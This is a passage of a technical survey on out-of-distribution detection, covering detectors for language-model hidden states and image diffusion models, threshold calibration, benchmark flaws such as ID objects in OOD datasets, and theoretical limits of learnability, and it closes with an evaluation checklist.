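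A model can produce good outputs for inputs from an unfamiliar source. In the translation tests, the relative input distance had an AUROC of 38.9% on legal texts, which shared more words with the training data than any other test set did. The model also translated these texts better than those from the other sources, so rejecting them would have been a mistake.

Ren and colleagues tried to predict output quality directly so that a system could withhold only the bad outputs, which they call selective generation. They compared each score's ranking of summaries with human ratings, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Among the BBC articles alone, perplexity had a τ of 0.256 and the relative output distance had 0.053. When they pooled summaries from all the sources, the distance did better, with 0.385 against 0.300 for perplexity, and the sum of the two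 scores' percentile ranks reached 0.415. Perplexity is therefore more useful for comparing familiar inputs, and the distance helps when unfamiliar ones are present.

### What averaging over tokens hides

Very different texts can have the same average token vector. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which every ID text has one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while every OOD text has one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds of text average about (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them.

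Their detector replaces the plain average with a weighted one. For a learned direction w, each token z gets a weight proportional to exp(β w·z), where β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point along w. With w = (1, 1) and β = 1, the ID tokens have w·z values of 2 and −2, so their weights are 0.982 and 0.018, and the weighted average of w·z is 1.93. Both OOD tokens have w·z = 0, so their average is 0. The squared difference between the two averages is 3.7, which now separates the texts. The detector learns many such directions from ID text and adds up the squared differences between a new text and the training texts. With β = 0 and enough directions, this sum reduces to the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

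On a PEGASUS model trained on XSum, this lowered the average FPR95 over four OOD datasets to 4.67%, compared with 39.69% for the Mahalanobis distance and 27.84% for the best alternative. On the CNN and Daily Mail articles, the FPR95 was 12.88%, compared with 92.16% for the Mahalanobis distance. Hofmann and colleagues did not include the relative distance in this comparison. On English–French translation, their detector still wrongly accepted 70.37% of OOD inputs, compared with 77.08% for the best alternative.

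A simpler way to keep token information is to compute a distance for each token position and use the largest. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this for robot controllers built on models that process images and language, and finds that it works better than computing a single distance.

### Unfamiliar compared with what?

A summariser fine-tuned on BBC articles has a clear training distribution, but a general language model is trained on a vast range of web text. That text is often undisclosed, so users can't check whether it included a particular topic or style. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that such broad training blurs the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs.

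Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, avoids the problem by defining OOD relative to the intended use. The engineer collects examples of the inputs that a deployed system should handle, fits the detector to their hidden features, and treats anything different as OOD. For a bank's chatbot, a request for a poem would be OOD even if the underlying model had trained on millions of poems. The score measures whether a request belongs to the bank's service, so it may not flag familiar kinds of questions that the model answers badly.

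### Hidden states of recent language models

*Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) applies this approach to Qwen3, a family of open-weight language models. The method averages the hidden features over all the tokens in a text and fits a single Gaussian to the averages from ID texts, without labels. The paper compares it with ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the same features. The table gives AUROC values for CLINC150, a dataset of chatbot requests, and for SST, a dataset of film reviews, with texts from other collections as the OOD inputs for SST. It also includes BERT, a much older and smaller language model, for comparison.

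| Model | CLINC150, Gaussian | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Gaussian | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.1% | 81.5% | 96.5% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 85.6% | 85.6% | 93.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 86.7% | 86.1% | 93.4% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 90.3% | 90.0% | 95.1% | 94.9% |

Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models grow. The two detectors do converge at 4 billion parameters, but the Gaussian was at least as good as the diffusion model on every Qwen3 model. Larger models clearly helped on CLINC150. On SST, the Gaussian did slightly better on BERT than on any Qwen3 model, and the best fine-tuned version of BERT reached 98.1%. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also reports a study in which fine-tuning LLaMA language models on ID data improved detection. The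 largest model in Barkley and colleagues' table is small by current standards, so the trend may not continue in much larger ones.

A system can run such a detector before the model writes anything, because the model computes the features of the user's text first. The system could then refuse the request or send it elsewhere without using computation to generate an answer. ReSCOPED added 5.4 milliseconds on the largest of the three Qwen3 models.

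The same approach works for image networks without classes. Barkley and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to the features of DINOv3, a general-purpose pretrained image network, with ImageNet-200 as the ID dataset. The average AUROC on SSB-hard and NINCO rose from 70.7% for the smallest version to 88.7% for the largest.

### Text length and backward rankings

A high AUROC on text may reflect something as simple as length. Saghir tested several scores on hidden features of the smallest Qwen3 model. On text messages with spam as the OOD class, one score had an AUROC of 91.9%. When Saghir compared only normal and spam messages of similar length, the AUROC fell to 53.0%. On prompts written to get around a model's restrictions, length matching lowered the same score's AUROC from 83.6% to 45.5%. Another score, a Mahalanobis-type distance on nine features that describe how the hidden states change from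 layer to layer, still separated the classes on both tasks after length matching.

That distance failed in a different way on hate speech. With ordinary posts as the ID reference, its AUROC was 44.4%, so it tended to rank hateful posts as slightly more familiar than ordinary ones. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples reached 64.4% with the same nine features, so the features did contain useful information.

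Saghir traces this to the spread of the two groups. A group's average squared distance from the reference mean equals the squared distance between the group's own mean and the reference mean, plus the group's variance. Suppose that, on one feature, the reference mean is 0, ID texts have mean 0 and variance 9, and OOD texts have mean 2 and variance 1. The average squared distance is 9 for ID texts and 4 + 1 = 5 for OOD texts. The OOD texts are closer to the reference mean on average, even though their own mean is farther away, because they vary much less.

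No simple correction works without labels. When Saghir used the labels to give both groups the same spread, the AUROC on hate speech rose to 54.5%, but on spam it fell from 74.2% to 63.6%. The backward ranking also appeared on toxic comments from another source (46.7%) and on ironic tweets (43.5%), but none of ten further evaluations showed a clear reversal. Toxicity and irony are also unusual tests of OOD detection, because toxic and ordinary comments can cover the same topics in similar language.

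### Inputs unfamiliar to an image generator

An image diffusion model also has no classes. Its error in restoring an image after noise is added can serve as an OOD score for whole images, as it does for features, but some unfamiliar images are easy to restore. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that this can make the error lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

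A version of their argument with one number per input shows why. Suppose ID inputs are −1 or 1, each half the time, and the OOD input is 0. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, the best denoiser turns a noisy value x into tanh(x), the average of the possible ID values weighted by their probability. When −1 and 1 are about equally likely given x, the prediction is near 0, which is correct for the OOD input. The average squared error is 0.45 for ID inputs and 0.39 for the OOD input. With a noise level of 0.5, the denoiser can usually recover the original ID value, and the errors are 0.07 and 0.63, so the OOD input has the larger error, as detection requires.

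The denoiser's sensitivity correctly ranks the OOD input above ID inputs even at the higher noise level. The denoiser's prediction changes fastest near x = 0, where it is least certain, so the average slope of tanh(x) is 0.61 for the OOD input and 0.45 for ID inputs. Javid and colleagues prove a similar result for ID data on two parallel planes with OOD data midway between them. This result motivates using sensitivity on real images but doesn't prove that it works for them, because their distribution is far more complicated.

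DUO combines both signals:

1. Add noise to the image, remove it with the diffusion model and record the reconstruction error.
2. Shift the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions, forwards and backwards, and record how the features at one intermediate layer change.
3. Find the directions in which those features change most, and add up the three largest eigenvalues of the changes. This is the sensitivity.
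4. Standardise both scores with held-out ID images and take their weighted sum.

Javid and colleagues measure sensitivity inside the network because later layers may cancel part of the response. To choose the layer without OOD samples, they test which layer's sensitivity best separates ID images from rotated or flipped copies. They also use ID images to set the relative weight of the two scores.

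Across all 12 ordered pairs of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA (a set of faces), DUO's average AUROC was 89.7%, compared with 83.8% for EigenScore, the best alternative. About two thirds of this 5.9-point gain came from the three pairs with SVHN as the OOD dataset. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and CIFAR-100 as the OOD dataset, DUO scored slightly below EigenScore (87.6% against 88.0%). On a CIFAR-100 model with faces as OOD inputs, DUO was close to chance at 54.4%, while another detector, DiffPath, reached 88.7%. DUO took 0.28 seconds per image, compared with 9.48 for EigenScore.

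Javid and colleagues call DUO training-free, meaning that it leaves a finished diffusion model unchanged. It still requires the weights of a diffusion model trained on the ID distribution and some ID images for calibration. A general-purpose image network may be the better choice for a user who only wants to detect unfamiliar photos. Barkley and colleagues fit a single Gaussian to features from the largest DINOv3 network and got an AUROC of 97.0% for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, with only one run of the network per image. That result doesn't show which images are out of distribution for a particular generator. DUO is useful for that because it uses the generator's own features.

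## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

Choosing a detector's threshold and testing the result both require data that played no part in building the detector.

### Three separate sets of data

The procedure has three steps:

1. Fit the detector on the training data.
2. Run separate ID inputs through the finished detector, sort their scores, and set the threshold so that the chosen share of them, often 95%, falls below it.
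3. Run OOD inputs that served neither for fitting nor for tuning, along with some further ID inputs, and count the errors of each kind.

A false alarm is an ID input that the detector rejects. If the engineer sets the threshold on the training data, the false-alarm rate on new inputs will be higher than expected, because the detector was fitted to those same training features. The extreme case is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. Every training vector is its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0, so the threshold would be 0 and the detector would reject practically every new input.

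A Mahalanobis detector has the same problem when training examples are scarce, as in Maciejewski and colleagues' simulation. This effect almost disappears with the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet-1K. But the network has also trained on those images, so their features may still lie closer to the class means than the features of new images do.

The held-out set has to be large enough for the intended threshold. If the engineer uses the k-th smallest of n held-out scores, new inputs from the same distribution will have an average false-alarm rate of

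1 − k/(n + 1)

With 999 inputs and k = 950, this average rate is 5%. The rate varies between held-out sets, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points for 999 inputs and 2.2 points for 99. An engineer with only 99 inputs who aims for 5% could therefore get anything from 1% to 10%. Related inputs, such as several scans of one patient, should go into the same set, since near-copies of training images would make the held-out scores too low.

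### When to set the threshold again

A threshold is valid only for one network and one distribution of ID inputs. Retraining or fine-tuning the network changes its features, so the engineer has to refit the detector and set a new threshold, even if the classifier's accuracy hasn't changed.

The ID inputs can also change while the network stays the same. Suppose that ID scores average 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, and the threshold of 1,098 gives 5% false alarms. If a new camera raises every score by 45, the false-alarm rate rises to about 26%. A jump in the number of alarms can therefore come from unfamiliar inputs or from a change like this one, and someone has to look at a sample of the rejected inputs to find out which.

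Zhang and colleagues built this kind of change into two of OpenOOD's benchmarks, which they call full-spectrum. These add corrupted photos, newly collected photos, and restyled images such as drawings to the ID test set, all showing classes that the network learned. Every approach they tested did much worse on these benchmarks than on the standard task. An engineer who wants the system to accept such images should include them in the held-out set, though this raises the threshold and lets more OOD inputs through.

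### Why most alarms can be false

FPR95 doesn't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the fraction of alarms that are correct does. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is 35%. The detector then flags 65 OOD inputs and 495 ID inputs, so about 12% of its alarms are correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID inputs | 9,405 | 495 | 9,900 |
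| OOD inputs | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The detector raises 560 alarms, of which 65 (about 12%) are real. A better detector would help little at this threshold. Even with an FPR95 of 0%, it would raise 100 real alarms and 495 false ones, so only 17% would be real.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more OOD inputs. The next table shows this trade-off if the ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that FPR95 is 35%. This detector would have an AUROC of about 92%.

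| ID inputs accepted | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77 | 990 | 7% |
| 95% | 65 | 495 | 12% |
| 99% | 38 | 99 | 28% |
| 99.5% | 29 | 50 | 37% |

The best row depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how common OOD inputs are. Moving from 95% to 99% avoids 396 false alarms but misses 27 more OOD inputs, so the 95% threshold is better only if a missed OOD input does more harm than about 15 false alarms. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were OOD, the detector would catch 650 of them at the 95% threshold and raise 450 false alarms, so 59% of its alarms would be real.

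### Tuning without outliers

Many detectors have settings besides the threshold, such as the layer, the number of neighbours or the share of activations to prune. Several early papers used the same OOD images to choose these settings and to report results. This overstates performance on unseen outliers and favours detectors with more settings. If 66 versions of a detector were equally good and their measured AUROCs varied independently with a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring one would appear nearly five points better than it is.

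Zhang and colleagues reserve validation images for tuning. For CIFAR-10, they set aside 1,000 ID test images and 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not appear in the OOD test set. For ImageNet-1K, they use 5,000 ID images and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. This is a clear improvement, but the validation outliers still come from the same source as one of the test datasets, and a deployed detector won't have that advantage.

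A user who has no outliers is safest with a detector that has no settings to tune, such as basic Mahalanobis on scaled features, or one whose settings depend on ID data alone. The user can also tune on artificial outliers, but these may lead to poor settings, as the results with adversarial images showed.

Another option is to leave out some classes, train a network on the rest, and tune the detector on the omitted classes. This requires control over training. Leaving the classes out only when fitting the detector isn't enough, because the original network has already learned to recognise them.

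If a few OOD datasets are available, the engineer can tune the detector on each in turn and test it on the others. If the results vary widely, the detector depends heavily on which outliers are used for tuning.

### Familiar objects in OOD datasets

An OOD dataset for ImageNet-1K shouldn't contain any object from ImageNet-1K's 1,000 classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*) inspected 400 random images from each of the common test datasets and found that many did contain such objects. Some images came from categories that overlap with ImageNet classes. For instance, the scenery dataset Places includes hayfields, and "hay" is an ImageNet class. Other images included an ImageNet object by accident, such as a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

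The table gives the share of images that contained ID objects. The last column is the FPR95 of an otherwise perfect detector that treats those images like any other ID image and so accepts 95% of them.

| OOD dataset | Images with ID objects | FPR95 of a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| Species | 57.0% | 54.2% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 39.5% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 24.3% |
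| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 19.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 4.7% |
| iNaturalist (plants) | 2.5% | 2.4% |

SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD test for ImageNet-1K. A perfect detector would therefore have an average near-OOD FPR95 of about 20%, so the 52.9% that Müller and Hein report for scaled features is somewhat less bad than it looks.

The hidden objects can also change how detectors compare. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed photos containing them from their sample of Species, a collection of animal, plant and fungus photos, the FPR95 of one vision transformer fell by 25.6 points with maximum softmax probability and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance. A strong network may accept a picture of a bat because it recognises oranges in the background, which the benchmark counts as a mistake, while a weaker network misses the oranges and rejects the picture.

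A high AUROC on Textures can be a warning sign. If a quarter of the images contain ID objects and score like ID images, the AUROC can't exceed about 87%. Cook and colleagues' flow reached 98.20% with a ResNet-50, so it must have rejected most of the images with ID objects too. It was probably responding to the unusual look of close-up patterns.

### NINCO and the noise tests

In the same paper, Bitterwolf and colleagues introduce a replacement dataset called NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), which has 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected each image themselves and left out doubtful cases. For example, they excluded Sumatran orangutans because the ImageNet class is labelled both "orangutan" and with the scientific name of the Bornean species.

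The 64 classes let an engineer see which objects a detector misses. A vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average FPR of the combinations tested, yet it accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, usually confusing them with sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. A similar transformer trained to recognise more classes correctly labelled 92% of the fur seal photos, so the photos contain enough information to tell the two animals apart.

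The paper also supplies the 17 noise tests, or "unit-tests", on which feature scaling helped the Mahalanobis detector. They include plain black, white and grey images, which a broken or covered camera could produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues count failed tests and keep the results out of the averages, because an average could hide a complete failure. ViM, the Mahalanobis distance and the relative Mahalanobis distance each failed several tests on at least 21 of 26 networks. With one transformer, ViM rejected every black image but accepted every white one. Scores based on the angle between feature vectors failed several tests on only seven networks. A detector that does well on photos may therefore need a simple extra check for blank images.

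NINCO is still in use. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes it and ImageNet-OOD as reliable benchmarks. ImageNet-OOD is a larger hand-checked collection, with 31,807 images in 637 classes. OpenOOD includes NINCO as its other near-OOD dataset for ImageNet-1K but leaves out the noise tests.

### What OpenOOD covers, and what it leaves out

OpenOOD v1.5 provides shared networks, datasets and code for 40 methods, and covers four standard benchmarks and the two full-spectrum ones. It leaves out two once-popular datasets of shrunken photos because processing had left visible traces that made detection trivial. Zhang and colleagues published the journal version in October 2024, and papers from 2026 still report results on it.

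Its results show how much an average can depend on easy far-OOD data. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, the pruning method ASH raised the far-OOD AUROC by 10.5 points over the softmax baseline, from 85.23% to 95.74%. On near-OOD images, it raised the AUROC by only 2.2 points, from 76.02% to 78.17%. Testing only on far-OOD datasets would therefore make ASH look much more useful than it is for detecting classes similar to the training classes.

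No method in the benchmark performed best on every test. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, ASH had an AUROC of 75.27%, far below the baseline's 88.03%. The nearest-neighbour detector scored above the baseline there but below it on ImageNet-1K. Results also depended on how the network was trained. When Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix, which mixes altered copies of each image, ASH's near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K rose by four points, more than its original lead over the baseline.

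Repeating the same training can also change the result. Over three training runs on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector had a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A one-point lead from a single run is therefore weak evidence that a new method is better.

OpenOOD's datasets are mostly everyday photos. Krumpl and colleagues point to two newer benchmarks, OpenMIBOOD for medical images and ICONIC-444 for industrial ones. Many methods that do well on natural photos do markedly worse on these benchmarks. An engineer working with scans or factory images should give more weight to those results than to a ranking on ImageNet.

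### Colours that a detector overlooks

OOD inputs in these fields often show a familiar subject with something extra, such as pen marks on skin. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detectors on such artefacts and found that detectors tend to do better when an artefact resembles the object the classifier was trained to examine. The title refers to an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit.

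This is surprising because researchers usually expect OOD inputs to be harder to detect the more they resemble the training data. With a classifier of reddish skin lesions, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The missed marks also made the classifier less accurate, by 9 points for black ink and 20 for purple.

The clearest evidence comes from a controlled test on chest X-rays. Anthony and colleagues trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which appears bright, and added small squares of varying brightness to the test images. Changing the squares from bright to dark lowered the Mahalanobis detector's average AUROC by 6.3 points. The researchers then darkened the hearts in the training images and trained new networks on them. With these networks, dark squares were easier to detect, and changing them to bright ones lowered the AUROC by 4.3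 points.

When the artefact's colour differed from the lesion's, AUROC across the skin-lesion tests fell by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for "confidence-based" ones. The "confidence-based" group includes every detector that uses the output or the penultimate layer, such as ViM, ASH and ReAct, so the comparison doesn't separate hidden features from logits.

Most of the 7.1-point drop comes from the ink test. Averaged over the 17 feature-based detectors, the gap was about 12 points for ink and 2 points for colour charts, which are small reference stickers in some photos. The size of the ink gap is uncertain because the supplement to *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* lists just 22 images with only red ink. The direction of the gap is better supported, because digitally recolouring the charts produced a gap for all 17 detectors.

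Feature-based detectors did at least as well as confidence-based ones overall. Several had AUROCs above 90% on the colour charts, where no confidence-based detector exceeded 77%. On ink that didn't match the lesions, however, the median AUROC was 64% for feature-based detectors and 72% for confidence-based ones.

Anthony and colleagues trace the effect to the directions in which training features vary most. Changing an artefact's colour tended to move the features along these directions, which the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight. Removing the five most colour-sensitive directions narrowed the gap for several detectors, but finding those directions required OOD images in both kinds of colour. Varying the colours during training had mixed effects, and the stronger version also lowered accuracy by 5.5 points.

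The scores are optimistic because, according to the supplement, Anthony and colleagues chose the settings with the highest test score separately for each kind of artefact. On the ResNet-18, they could choose among 66 layers for the Mahalanobis detector, while maximum softmax probability had no settings to choose. At some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple, so a study of a single layer could have missed the effect of ink colour.

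### What no test can guarantee

A detector can pass every available test and still fail on a kind of input it wasn't tested on. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies when a method trained only on ID examples can learn to separate them from OOD inputs with as few errors as desired.

Even if ID and OOD inputs never overlap, the training examples may not show where the boundary between them lies. Suppose the training examples have a single feature, with values 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The ID inputs might fill the whole range from 0 to 1, or only tiny intervals around those three values, with OOD inputs in between. A detector should accept 0.5 in the first case and reject it in the second, but the training examples are the same in both. More examples would make the gaps smaller but never rule out the second case.

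Learning becomes possible with further assumptions. In the table, "eventually" means that enough examples will always bring the error down to the desired level, but there may be no upper limit on how many are needed across distributions. "With a fixed number" means that the same number of examples is enough for every distribution that meets the assumptions.

| Assumption | Learnable eventually? | Learnable with a fixed number of examples? |
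|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap wider than τ separates them | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the ID or OOD density is smooth | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a limited size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex (no holes or dents) | No, with two or more features | No |
| No overlap, a convex ID region and a continuous ID distribution | Yes | No |

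In the second row, every OOD input is farther than τ from all possible ID inputs, so a detector can accept anything within τ of a training example without accepting any OOD inputs. This is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. As the training examples fill the ID region, it will accept nearly all ID inputs.

In practice, nobody can determine τ from the training data, because it depends on OOD inputs that haven't arrived yet. Covering the feature space can also take an enormous number of examples. Ten intervals of length τ cover a line ten times as long as τ, but a grid with ten intervals for each of 20 features has 10²⁰ cells. The gap must also exist in the features that the detector uses, and a network can remove it, as when the classifier trained without dogs gave dogs features similar to those of cats.

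Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties of this kind. A good test result is therefore evidence about OOD inputs similar to those in the test, and may not hold for others.

Detectors need a separate defense against deliberately crafted inputs. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) found that none of 16 post-hoc detectors handled such inputs adequately, although two based on the Mahalanobis distance detected some.

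### A checklist for someone else's detector

- List what the detector needs, including any training data, labels or sample outliers, and check that all of it is available for the network in question.
- Find out which images the developers used to choose the settings. If they used the test outliers, look for results with default settings.
- Read the near-OOD results separately from the far-OOD ones, dataset by dataset, and check how many of the supposed OOD images contain familiar objects.
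- Check which definition of FPR95 the paper uses.
- Look for results on several networks, preferably including one with the same architecture and training as the network to be protected.
- Compare the detector with maximum softmax probability, energy and a Mahalanobis distance on scaled features, all on the same network.
- Check the number of OOD images and training runs. With 100 OOD images and an FPR95 of 35%, the standard error is nearly five points.
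- Try black, white and grey images, and add likely artefacts in several colours.
- Set the threshold on held-out inputs from the actual application, then estimate how many alarms a day it will raise and how many of them will be real.
- Decide who will review the alarms, and which changes to the network or the inputs will require a new threshold.
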